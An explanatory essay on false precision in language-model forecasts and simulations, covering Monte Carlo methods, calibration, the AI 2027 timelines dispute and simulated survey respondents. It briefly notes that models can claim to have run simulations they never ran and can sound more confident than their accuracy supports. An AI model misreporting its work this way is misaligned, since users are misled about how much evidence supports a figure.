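# Spurious quantitative rigor in model-generated forecasts and simulations

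## What spurious quantitative rigor is

Spurious quantitative rigor is the use of numerical precision or statistical methods that the answer's inputs do not support. People have long produced it by doing calculations about things they never measured. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce it too, because a user can ask about almost any future event and get probabilities, cost ranges and simulation results within a minute.

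In an invented example, a user describes a planned railway in a paragraph or two, attaches no data, and asks a model whether the line will open within 48 months. The reply gives a 63.3% chance and attributes it to 10,000 simulated schedules. It also gives a 10th to 90th percentile cost range of $4.59 to $5.41 billion, and lists land purchase (90.6%) as a more likely cause of delay than tunnelling (9.4%).

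Whether a figure like 63.3% is spuriously rigorous depends on what went into it, so nobody can tell from the figure alone. An insurer with a million similar policies can justify stating a claim rate to a tenth of a percentage point. The railway forecast has spurious rigor in both its digits and its method. Reporting 63.3% implies that somebody could distinguish it from 63.2%, and citing "10,000 simulated schedules" implies that somebody had a schedule worth simulating.

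Precision is the fineness of a figure, or how closely repeated measurements agree, while accuracy is how close the figure is to the truth. A kitchen scale with a bent spring may show 412.6 grams every time for a bag that weighs 500. "More likely than not" can be accurate without being precise. A forecast can therefore be spuriously rigorous and still turn out to be correct. If the railway ends up costing exactly $5 billion, the middle of the forecast's range, the forecast was correct by luck, because the result gives the range no more support than it had before.

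Scientists and engineers have long guarded against excess digits by following the convention of significant figures, which is to report only the digits their measurements support. Somebody who says a village is "about five miles off" has not measured the distance to the nearest centimeter, so a converter that turns the remark into 8.04672 kilometers adds false precision. The convention applies to the final figure. Carrying extra digits through a calculation is good practice because it keeps rounding errors from accumulating. Rounding the railway's 63.3% to "about 60%" would be an improvement, but it would not address the 10,000 simulated schedules.

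### The statistical terms

Monte Carlo simulation works out what a set of uncertain inputs implies for a result. In *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress, uses the example of building a house. Each remaining job has a shortest, most likely and longest duration, such as three, four and six days to install drywall. The computer picks a random duration for every job, works out the finish date, and repeats this thousands of times. The plan had the house finished on February 10. About 7% of the simulated houses were finished by then, and a builder who wanted to be 70% certain of finishing on time would have to promise March 2. The simulation takes the durations as given. In a real analysis, GAO notes, they would come from in-depth interviews with people who know the work.

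March 2 is the 70th percentile of that forecast, meaning that 70% of the simulated houses are finished by then. A percentile range runs between two such points. The 10th to 90th percentile range, which the railway forecast uses for its cost, should contain the true value 80% of the time. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* gives a real case, a veterans' medical center in Las Vegas. In the simulation, the 50th percentile for the handover date was March 1, 2012, and the 80th was May 17. The actual handover was on December 14, 2011, between the 5th and 10th percentiles, so it came before the start of a 10th to 90th percentile range.

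A sound 10th to 90th percentile range misses the true value one time in five, so one miss proves little. Measuring coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated range, takes many cases. If an estimator gives such ranges for the costs of 50 projects and 40 of the true costs fall inside, coverage is 80%, as it should be. If only 20 do, coverage is 40% and the ranges are too narrow.

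Calibration is the corresponding test for probabilities. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 70 of them. The test needs many forecasts, because a single outcome, such as whether the railway opens in time, can't show whether 63.3% was right. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) pairs calibration with resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be dry.

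The railway forecast's claim about land and tunnels borrows from Bayesian statistics, which uses evidence to update a starting probability. Suppose a lamp goes out and its owner, from experience, assigns prior probabilities of 80% to a dead bulb and 20% to a power cut. Then she notices that the house opposite is dark too. If she thinks that is ten times as probable in a power cut as with a dead bulb, the likelihood ratio is 10. Her prior odds on a power cut were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 10 gives 10 to 4, a posterior probability of 10/14, or about 71%. She calculated the 71% from the priors and the likelihood ratio, which were her own judgments.

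### Three faults that look alike

A figure like 63.3% can be flawed in three ways that people tend to confuse: nobody computed it, somebody computed it correctly but from guesses, or the range around it is too narrow.

A language model writes by repeatedly producing likely text, and a sentence reporting 10,000 simulations is likely in a forecast. The model can therefore write that sentence without running a simulation. Many current systems can also write and run a program, and the sentence reads exactly the same when they have done so. A model's statements of confidence raise the same doubt. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that these statements are also generated text, and that training teaches a model how people talk about being sure, which is different from how often they are right.

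People were producing spurious figures long before machines were. Max Singer of the Hudson Institute, a policy research group, named them in his 1971 article "The Vitality of Mythical Numbers", which The Arizona Skeptic reprinted in 1992. A mythical number is one that officials, newspapers and researchers pass along as fact although it has no real basis. Singer writes that in the early 1950s a US Senate committee put the country's annual gambling take at $20 billion. A staff member later explained that one source had said $12 billion and another $30 billion, and the committee had picked $20 billion as a balance between them.

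In Singer's main example, somebody did compute the number, and the arithmetic is correct. The usual estimate of what heroin addicts stole in New York City started from 100,000 addicts, each with a $30-a-day habit, for a total of $1.1 billion a year. Because a fence pays a quarter or less of what stolen goods are worth, the addicts would have had to steal goods worth $4 to $5 billion.

Singer then estimated how much was stolen in the city by anyone, addict or not. Retail sales were about $15 billion a year, so if shoplifters took 1% of that, they stole $150 million. Half a million burglaries at $200 each added $100 million, and street robbery added some more. Even if addicts had committed all of these thefts, they would have stolen about $300 million. Singer thought $250 million was a better estimate and, if anything, too high.

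In the reprint, his check multiplies 800,000 robberies by $100 each and gets $8 million instead of $80 million. This error is easy to find and hardly matters, because the total stays near $300 million either way. The $4 to $5 billion estimate had no such error, yet it was too large by a factor of ten or more. Similar figures persisted after he exposed this one. Thirteen years later, in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, Reuter (1984) was still questioning the common estimates of addict numbers and drug crime.

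Guessed inputs are the hardest of the faults to see because checking the calculation doesn't reveal them. A reviewer can rerun the railway simulation, get 63.3% again (or 63.1%, with different random draws), confirm the percentiles, and find every step correct. The results are the same whether the fourteen months for land purchase was guessed or measured. In *An Introduction to Mathematics*, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1911) gave the example of a house. If we assume that building costs a shilling per cubic foot, we can calculate the cost of any house exactly, but the bill for an actual house may be very different. To find the fault, a reviewer needs knowledge from outside the calculation, such as the retail sales and number of households that Singer used.

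A range can be too narrow even when none of its inputs are guesses. Suppose every cost in the railway forecast came from a signed contract and the program ran properly, but the calculation left out the chance that the government moves the route. The range of $4.59 to $5.41 billion, about 8% either side of the middle, could then be far too narrow, and a reader couldn't tell from a log of the run or a source for each input. Conversely, an estimator who has only guesses, and who admits that land purchase might take anything from six months to five years, will get a wide range that may be honest. Comparing forecasts with outcomes exposes ranges that are too narrow. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found such ranges in language models' forecasts of stock returns.

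### What language models change

The gambling and heroin figures needed no computer, but looking thorough now takes less work. For the Las Vegas medical center, the project executive first listed 22 risks. GAO then interviewed 14 experts, identified 11 more risks, and merged or dropped some until 20 remained. The construction schedule had 6,098 activities, and GAO attached risks to 3,193 of them. The analysis was right that the official deadline of August 29, 2011 was out of reach, but the handover still came earlier than at least 90% of the simulated dates, so this work did not guarantee a good forecast. Still, a reader who saw percentiles in a document like this could fairly infer that people had asked questions to produce them. A language model can write the railway paragraph, with the same vocabulary, from the question alone.

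Researchers have measured what happens when a sign of effort in prose becomes easy to produce. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. More complex writing went with better odds of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers written without a model's help, but with worse odds among papers that showed signs of such help. Their detector works from abstracts and will misclassify some papers, and the models of that period are now old. Still, *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found a similar reversal on a jobs platform. Applications that took more effort used to carry stronger signals to employers, but among those written with the platform's AI tool, more effort went with weaker signals.

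Neither study covered simulations or percentile ranges, so applying the result to numbers is an inference, though it seems a small one. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) already describes papers by AI agents that present thin results with clean figures and properly formatted references, and a percentile range is no harder to generate than a reference.

Before the 2026 soccer World Cup, the betting site Action Network gave the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than 1,200 data points and published 57 pages of match predictions, with France beating Argentina in the final. Another site, World Soccer Talk, had Google's Gemini weigh playing style, climate, squad depth and managers, and got Spain as the most likely winner. Chapados (2026), in *Can AI beat the house?*, reported that a plain request to Gemini for a prediction, mentioning none of these factors, also gave Spain. This is one anecdote,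 and the longer analysis may have had other uses, but it seems to have added very little reason to believe that Spain would win.

Readers could in principle make up for all this by checking more. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models why they may not. Readers in the model can ignore a paper, trust it, or spend limited attention on verifying it. As the effort needed to write a paper falls toward zero, the number of papers grows without limit while the number that readers can verify stays fixed, so the verified share shrinks to nothing. Readers then rely on reputation. If a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right one does good, they end up believing every author whose papers they think are right more than two-thirds of the time, and ignoring everybody else. This result is theoretical, with no data behind it, and if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing,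 readers verify more than before.

How hard a forecast is to check probably depends on what needs checking. A second model could rerun the railway simulation for a few cents, but someone would still have to go through the records of earlier projects along that route to find out how long land purchase takes there.

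## Simulations that run on guessed inputs

Before a computer can run a Monte Carlo forecast, somebody has to choose the structure of the calculation and a distribution for each input. In the railway forecast, the language model had to make both choices from the user's short description. Suppose it then actually wrote and ran a program.

A simple structure has two stages, buying the land and then building and testing the railway line. The language model gives land purchase a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 14 months and a standard deviation of 6, so about two-thirds of the draws fall between 8 and 20 months. It gives building and testing a mean of 30.6 months and a standard deviation of 8. All four numbers are guessed inputs, and so is the bell shape. That shape is a slightly odd choice because a bell curve has no lower limit, and about 100 of the 10,000 draws give land purchase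 a negative duration.

The simulation draws a duration for each stage from the guessed bell curves, adds the two, and counts how often the total is 48 months or less. If the durations vary independently (in practice, whatever delays one stage may well delay the other), their sum also follows a bell curve, with a mean of 14 + 30.6 = 44.6 months and a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10 months. The 48-month deadline is 3.4 months above the mean, or 0.34 standard deviations, and 63.3% of a bell curve lies below that point. Reporting 63.3% in the summary is one more choice by the language model, which could have written "about 60%".

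### What more draws can fix

Ten thousand random draws won't match the bell curve perfectly, so the program's answer has some sampling error. For a probability, the usual formula multiplies the chance of success by the chance of failure, divides by the number of draws, and takes the square root:

√(0.633 × 0.367 / 10,000) ≈ 0.005

With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about half a percentage point. If the user ran the same program again, the answer would usually land within one point of 63.3%, so the draws don't even support the decimal place.

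A million draws would reduce the sampling error to a twentieth of a percentage point, so the user could be confident that these guesses imply 63.3% rather than 63.5%. The draws are unnecessary in this case, because a printed table of the bell curve gives the exact answer that infinitely many draws would approach. That answer still assumes that the railway takes 44.6 months on average, a number that a language model made up.

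The chance of opening in time falls to 43.6% if the true mean is five months longer, at 49.6, and rises to 80.0% if it is five months shorter. Five months would be a small error for a guess about a line that nobody has surveyed. The Las Vegas medical center was already under construction when GAO analysed its schedule, and the middle estimate for the handover was still two and a half months off. The guessed spread also matters. Keeping the mean at 44.6 but raising the standard deviation from 10 to 15 gives a 59% chance, and lowering it to 5 gives 75%.

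Near the middle of the curve, each month of error in the mean changes the answer by almost four percentage points. An error of four days therefore changes it as much as the sampling error from 10,000 draws does.

An obvious remedy is to include the doubt in the simulation by drawing the mean itself at random, around 44.6 with a standard deviation of five months, before drawing the durations. That standard deviation is also a guess. The answer then comes to about 62%, close to the earlier result, because the chance that the guessed mean is too low roughly cancels the chance that it is too high. Somebody who has to bet on the railway today could reasonably use "about 60%". But the single figure doesn't show how far better information might move it, which a reader needs to know when deciding whether to pay for a land survey.

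### One structure out of several

Besides using guessed numbers, the program assumes that building can't begin until the company has bought all the land. Real companies often build on one stretch while still negotiating for another. If building starts halfway through land purchase, the same four guesses give an 89% chance of opening within 48 months. The language model could instead keep the stages in sequence and include a 20% chance that the government moves the route and delays the project by 18 months. That version gives a 52% chance but requires two more guesses.

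An engineer could defend any of these structures, but the user sees only the one that produced 63.3%. Varying the inputs within one structure, however widely, doesn't reveal this structural uncertainty, because every draw shares the same assumption about when building starts.

Statisticians call a related problem "forking paths". An analyst makes many choices, such as which cases to drop and which variables to adjust for, and other reasonable choices might have produced a different result. In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* (2024), Jessica Hullman considers what happens when a language model makes these choices. One fear she describes is the "lowest common denominator" analysis, in which the user pastes in some data and a question and the model runs whatever method is most popular. The same might happen with forecasts. Adding up stages is a conventional way to model a project, so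 a language model will probably choose it often, and a user who asks three times and gets three similar programs may take their similarity as confirmation.

Her essay was written to provoke discussion at a workshop and reports no experiment. Hullman also argues that human analysts already run too few sensitivity analyses, which vary a calculation's inputs and assumptions to see how far the result moves, and pay too little attention to the ones they run. She thinks this is partly because nobody can keep every assumption in mind at once, and she suggests designing assistants that track the assumptions and interrupt the analyst at the right moments. That seems more practical now than when she wrote it. A current language model could program all three versions of the railway in about a minute and report 52%, 63% and 89% together, but only if the user asked for this or the developer made it the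 default.

Forecasting without data is also worse in one respect than the problem Hullman discusses. An analyst with a data set can at least reject a structure that fits it badly, but the railway's user attached no data, so nothing in the conversation can rule out any structure.

### Squiggle AI

Squiggle is a programming language for this kind of estimate. Users can write a range such as "1 to 4" where other languages expect a single number. Its developers at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) found that even experts struggled to program in it and often made mistakes. They then released Squiggle AI, which takes a question in ordinary English and has a language model write the program.

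The tool works in stages, each with its own instructions. The language model first writes a program with some tests, then repairs it until it runs. Next, it checks the results and revises the estimates if a test fails or an output seems suspicious. Finally, it tidies the code and explains the variables. The user can repeat or skip these last two stages. At release, the tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. A typical run then took 20 seconds to 3 minutes, cost 10 to 35 cents, and produced 100 to 200 lines of code.

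The revising stage catches blunders, such as a cost with three extra zeros. But an output looks suspicious only when it differs from what the language model expected, so those expectations can influence the final result. The result is therefore only partly an independent check on the language model's opinion.

One of QURI's example programs estimates that a subscription to the chat service Slack would bring a ten-person nonprofit about ten times what it costs. The program assumes that a searchable chat history saves each user one to four hours a month. If the true saving were ten minutes, most of the benefit would disappear. Another example puts the chance of an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) within ten years at 24%. A third estimates that smoking gives a teenager $500 to $2,000 a year in social capital, and QURI itself calls this example clearly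 overconfident.

Ozzie Gooen of QURI also noticed that Claude was sometimes very reluctant to say which of several decisions was best, but immediately ranked them when he asked it to estimate the impact of each and rank them. The ranking included the same judgment Claude had been reluctant to make, along with numerical estimates, and it's hard to see what Claude could have learned in between.

QURI recommends the tool for quick sanity checks and first drafts. Gooen reports that building an estimate now takes him 10 to 30 minutes instead of two or three hours. But QURI tells users not to trust the default distributions or the key assumptions. It says the outputs often omit important considerations and are often highly overconfident, despite warnings in the instructions. The tool does not search the web for data. QURI had no quantitative measure of how good the estimates were, partly because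 nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most things.

It also reports that "different runs reach very different results", so it advises generating two to four versions of each estimate. This is good advice because the spread between versions shows some of the uncertainty about inputs and structure that a single run hides. It probably doesn't show all of it, because the same language model writes every version. If the model's estimate of how long people spend searching for old messages is wrong, it may well be wrong in every version.

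### The dispute over AI 2027

People also build simulations on guesses. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems become superintelligent during 2027. The group also released a simulation of when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. It published the simulation's code, so outsiders could check it.

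The simpler version of the simulation extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times people on a set of tasks, then finds an AI's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to a given level, such as 80%. The simulation starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and computes when it will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while the other guessed a month and a half.

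The forecasters gave a weight of 40 to 45% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, even before the simulation allows for AI speeding up AI research.

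Much of the criticism came from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date whether AI can now do 15 minutes of work or a nanosecond of it. A Reddit user who changed the 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a median arrival date of 2035. The 10% was one of the most influential numbers in the simulation, but the program kept it fixed in every run while drawing many other inputs at random thousands of times.

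titotal also showed how little the measurements could settle. There were only 11 data points, and two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fit them about equally well. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months by then. A second, more complex version of the simulation came with a curve fitted to scores on a research benchmark, but the program didn't use the fit. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and these differed considerably from what the curve implied. Lifland said that the fit had informed the choices. A reader of the write-up could easily have thought that it supplied them.

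The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and defended the superexponential curve in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argued that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an ordinary exponential can't reach in finite time. They also thought that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than doubling it from one minute to two. They replied to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because an AI that weak would be at an earlier and slower point on the curve.

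The answer to the nanosecond test seems right to methodical readers only if they already accept the disputed claim that doubling speed depends on the horizon.

 

The argument from infinite horizons is stronger, but it concerns where the curve ends up and is little help in estimating how fast the doublings shrink today. In a comment under the critique, titotal calculated that on the median settings the horizon would eventually grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, which leaves no time to train a new system. Lifland later tried to estimate the shrinkage from his own coding experience, without checking how it would affect the forecast. He got about 7% per doubling when he compared hours with weeks, and about 30% when he compared weeks with years. Applied from the start, 7% would put the infinite horizon 64 months away, and 30% would put it 15 months away.

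Fixing one bug that titotal had found moved the forecast's median date by nine months. All the fixes together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project calls this sort of revision normal in a young field, and it may be, but running more simulation draws would not have revealed the errors.

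In December 2025 the group replaced the simulation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that only some of its inputs are based on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". With every input at its median, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031 in the new version, compared with January 2027 in the old one. About one year of the difference came from new estimates of the inputs. The rest came mostly from changes to the calculation, such as allowing for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. The group says that these changes shifted its views more than the new evidence did, a rare example of a forecaster estimating the size of structural uncertainty.

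One of the forecasters had commented under titotal's post that the superexponential curve didn't affect the forecast much, but in the new version it did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that switching to an ordinary exponential delayed the full automation of coding by five years with his inputs. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that changing the number that controls the shrinkage could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

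Kwa built a simulation with 8 inputs instead of 33 and left out the time horizon. It put the near-complete automation of AI research in 2032, and he concluded that the larger model's results hold up fairly well under simplification. This gives some reassurance about the model's structure but less about its inputs, because Kwa describes his own as "basically educated guesses" that he took from other timeline models and from asking around, and two forecasts that share guesses will tend to agree.

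AI Futures Project is still revising its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By mid-2026, the group conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", and it added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates. The forecasters found this encouraging, though they noted that they might have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views. They also estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. So the scenario has held up better than a reader of the critique might have expected, but this doesn't show that the original curve was sound.

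### Whether a flawed simulation is still useful

*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to the critique, accepts the technical criticisms. Its author had tried the code earlier and set the probability of superexponential growth to roughly zero because it looked suspicious. But the reply objects that titotal, while suitably unsure about the dates, is much more confident about the philosophical conclusion that people shouldn't base decisions on models like this one.

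AI Futures Project defends using guessed inputs with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The degree costs a lot now and pays off over decades, so it is a worse bet if AI will soon do most legal work. Someone who ignores that possibility because they won't put a number on it is still acting as if the chance were small. The group would rather combine intuition with a simulation than rely on intuition alone. It also compares its work to military wargames, which can leave planners better prepared even when the games get the details wrong. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland says the team wrote the scenario because it knew of no good ones that played the future all the way through.

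This is a good defence of having a number, but a prospective law student needs to know only whether the chance is nearer 10% or 50%, and would decide the same way at 30% as at 31.4%. Publishing the simulation also let titotal read the code and find the bug, which deserves more emphasis in the defence. The railway's user has no code to check, only a sentence that mentions 10,000 schedules.

In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight asks what the mathematics adds to a forecast. A forecaster can think hard and make up some numbers, or think hard, make up a formal model, and put made-up numbers into it. People find the second kind of forecast harder to argue with, although it also relies on made-up numbers.

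Dynomight thinks simulation works best when a system follows well-understood rules whose combined behaviour is complicated. Climate is a good example because scientists broadly understand how clouds, sea currents, ice and vegetation affect one another, but no one can work through all the interactions in their head. Simulation is a poor way to predict how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105, because a proper simulation would have to cover most of world politics, and an error anywhere could ruin it. Dynomight would put more trust in a forecaster who starts from the nine countries added in the past 80 years, guesses about 18, and adjusts from there.

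By this standard, the Las Vegas medical center was a reasonable subject for simulation. Its schedule showed which activities had to wait for others, but there were thousands of them, so nobody could trace by eye how a delay in one would spread. The railway forecast, by contrast, adds two guesses together. Dynomight thinks AI 2027's simpler simulation is closer to the railway forecast than it looks, because it basically predicts how fast one line on a graph will rise. Dynomight even thinks the mathematics made the forecast seem weaker than it was, since critics could attack the equations while the measured trend kept going up.

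As an alternative, dynomight drew 50 plausible curves by hand over METR's data and counted how many had reached each threshold by each year. For tasks that take a person one year, the median was 2034.8, with a 10th to 90th percentile range from 2029.5 to 2041.4. These decimals have no more support than the one in 63.3%, but anyone looking at the chart can see that the curves are hand-drawn.

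## Simulated survey respondents and their unlimited sample sizes

Language models can simulate people as well as schedules. Suppose the user in the railway example also wants to know whether residents along the route support the line. The user could ask the model to answer as a 45-year-old nurse who rents near the planned station, then as a retired farmer whose field the line would cross, and so on through 1,000 invented residents. If 500 say yes, the model can report 50% support with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, as a polling company would.

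Researchers usually base these descriptions, called personas, on real people. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) started with ratings from 522 people, who had scored the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For each rating, Hoq and Weninger gave a model the headline and a short description of the person that always included political affiliation and sometimes included age, gender or education. The model replied with a single number. They then ran the same statistical tests on the human and model ratings.

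When a pollster picks residents at random, their answers should differ from the whole population's only by chance, and that difference tends to shrink as the sample grows. Simulated residents all come from the model, so surveying more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the model's average answer.

### A narrower interval around the wrong value

For a yes-or-no question, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share saying yes and n is the number of respondents. With a 50% share, the margin is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 respondents and 0.31 for 100,000. To increase the sample that much, a polling company would have to interview 99,000 more people, while someone simulating respondents would only have to run the program longer.

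Suppose real support is 42%, so the model is 8 points off. With 100 simulated residents, the margin of error is 9.8 points, and the interval would include the true figure about 64% of the time. With 1,000 residents it would include it about 0.1% of the time, and with 100,000 practically never.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, compare a model to a call center with a small hidden staff of real people who take turns answering the phone. A caller who phones 100,000 times will learn exactly what the staff thinks, but if the staff has 50 people, the caller has still heard from only 50 people.

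### Simulated forecasters and households

Every quarter, about 40 experts forecast US growth, unemployment and other figures for the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, found participants' names in the Philadelphia Fed's published acknowledgments and wrote a persona for each from public details such as degrees, employers and job titles. They gave the personas the economic data available at the time and the median forecasts from past surveys. For real GDP and unemployment, the simulated forecasts were more accurate than the experts' in 63 to 81% of the surveys.

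The researchers then removed parts of the prompt. Leaving out the personal details raised the average error for real GDP by 4 to 15%, while leaving out the past human medians raised it by 53 to 757%. The simulated panel therefore did well largely by reworking the real panel's earlier answers, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that models should support human forecasters, not replace them. On a question that no human panel has answered, such as when the railway will open, a simulated panel would lack these medians, the most useful part of the prompt.

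Most of these surveys also took place before the models' training data ended, so a model might have remembered the outcomes. Hansen and colleagues found that their models recalled historical figures poorly, which counts against this explanation, but a San Francisco Fed paper, *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), gives reason to worry. Alam, Boyle and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025 for US inflation in the current month and the next twelve, making nearly 10,000 requests, all without personas. They also had the same model pretend it was an earlier date, going back to January 2019.

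For current-month inflation, the model's mean squared error was 2.2 times that of the Cleveland Fed's daily estimates on pretend dates up to April 2023, when the model's training data ended by one account. In the real-time test, the ratio was 7.3. The model's forecasts for later months hardly changed from one month to the next, regardless of how inflation moved.

One result suggests that some of the earlier accuracy came from training data that included the outcomes. When the researchers set the date to May 2021 and asked about inflation in May 2022, 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%. The actual figure was 8.53%, although inflation had never passed 5% in the ten years before May 2021.

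GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and had no internet access in this test, so a current model that looks up the latest figures may well do better. GPT-4 Turbo's real-time estimates for the current month were typically off by only about 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the Cleveland Fed. But each monthly figure averaged about 700 answers, so sampling error can explain very little of GPT-4 Turbo's error.

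Averages also hide how much people disagree. In the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, the 10th percentile for expected inflation over the next year is −1% and the 90th is 15%. Rillo (2025), in *Representative Agents in Disguise*, gave models the demographics of real participants along with local news articles. The average simulated forecast rose and fell with the real average, but real households tend to stay optimistic or pessimistic from month to month, while the simulated ones mostly moved together. Demographics affected the simulated answers about a tenth as much as the real ones. Rillo also found leakage. When told to use nothing from after mid-2019 and asked about future risks, the models mentioned something related to COVID-19 in as many as 95.6% of their answers.

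*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists six other studies in which models' answers varied less than people's. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) describes experiments in which simulated participants came closer to the correct answer than real people would, which is a fault in a survey of what people believe.

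If simulated answers vary too little, the margin of error is too small even before anyone adds respondents. For an average, the margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the answers, divided by the square root of their number. The standard deviation in the New York Fed's survey is 11.2 percentage points, so 1,000 households give a margin of about 0.7 points. The same number of simulated households with a quarter of that spread would give 0.17. Too little variation could also make a simulation badly wrong about how many households expect inflation above 10%, even if its average was perfect.

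### When a model reads its own answers

A user can simulate each resident in a separate conversation or ask for 100 residents in one long reply. In the long reply, the input for each new answer includes the earlier ones, so the order of the residents can affect their answers.

The order of responses in a real poll shouldn't matter. A pollster can shuffle the completed questionnaires and get the same result. Statisticians call observations exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable.

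Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which is that expected future beliefs equal present ones. Someone who expects to end up giving an event a 30% chance should already give it 30%. *Martingale Score* (2025) explains that nobody should be able to predict from a prior alone which way a Bayesian's belief will move. The woman whose lamp went out gave a power cut a 20% chance before she looked outside. If the house opposite would be dark 90% of the time in a power cut and 9% of the time with a dead bulb, she has about a 25% chance of seeing a dark house, which would raise her probability to 71%, and about a 75% chance of seeing lights, which would lower it to just under 3%. The weighted average of the two is 20%, where she started.

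The same applies to a simulated poll. Suppose the model gives resident number 100 a 50% chance of supporting the railway. If it first generates 99 other residents, that chance will rise in some runs and fall in others, but the average over many runs should stay at 50%, because invented residents provide no information about real ones.

Falck, Wang and Holmes tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), using artificial data whose true pattern they knew, and found violations in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Predictions held steady over short runs of generated data but drifted over longer ones. The researchers call this "introspective hallucination", because the model's predictions change on average when it has seen nothing new except its own output. In their example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model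 to fill in the rest. The predicted outcome could depend on which missing patient the model generates first.

Those models are old, but *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also reports drift on multiple-choice questions, early in the sequence of answers. Extra training greatly reduced it. Madden recommends the simpler precaution of drawing each simulated answer independently, so that no answer can influence the next. Independent draws would not correct the 8-point error in the railway poll, which would be the same in every fresh conversation.

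### How many people a model is worth

Readers cannot judge the accuracy of simulated answers from their number, so researchers have proposed reporting an effective sample size, the number of real people who would provide equally good information. When true support is 42%, a random sample of n residents has a typical error of √(0.42 × 0.58 / n), which is 8 percentage points when n is about 38. If the model is usually off by 8 points on questions like this one, its 100,000 simulated residents provide about as much information as 38 real ones.

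To estimate this number, Huang and colleagues start with questions that real people have already answered. They build an interval for each question from a few simulated answers, then keep adding answers until the intervals miss the real results too often. For a new, similar question, they use the largest number of answers reached before that happens. They also widen every interval by a fixed factor, and correct for this when they convert the result into an equivalent number of people. GPT-4o's simulated answers were equivalent to those of about 58 people on American opinion questions. For predicting how students would do on math questions, each of the eight models tested was equivalent to about 20 people or fewer.

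Newer models have not done much better. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They used a slightly different measure, based on average squared error, and mostly asked the models directly for the percentage of people who would choose each option. The models were worth 6 to 23 people on 961 older survey questions and 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls run after the models' training. The newer polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better.

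Having a model play 16 separate personas didn't consistently beat asking it for the percentages. So the user asking about the railway might learn as much from one question about overall support as from 1,000 invented residents, and that answer would not come with a margin of error.

Asking several models doesn't help much either. If the 16 models made unrelated errors, together they would be as informative as 207 people on the older surveys. They were actually as informative as 25 people, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second best was off in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

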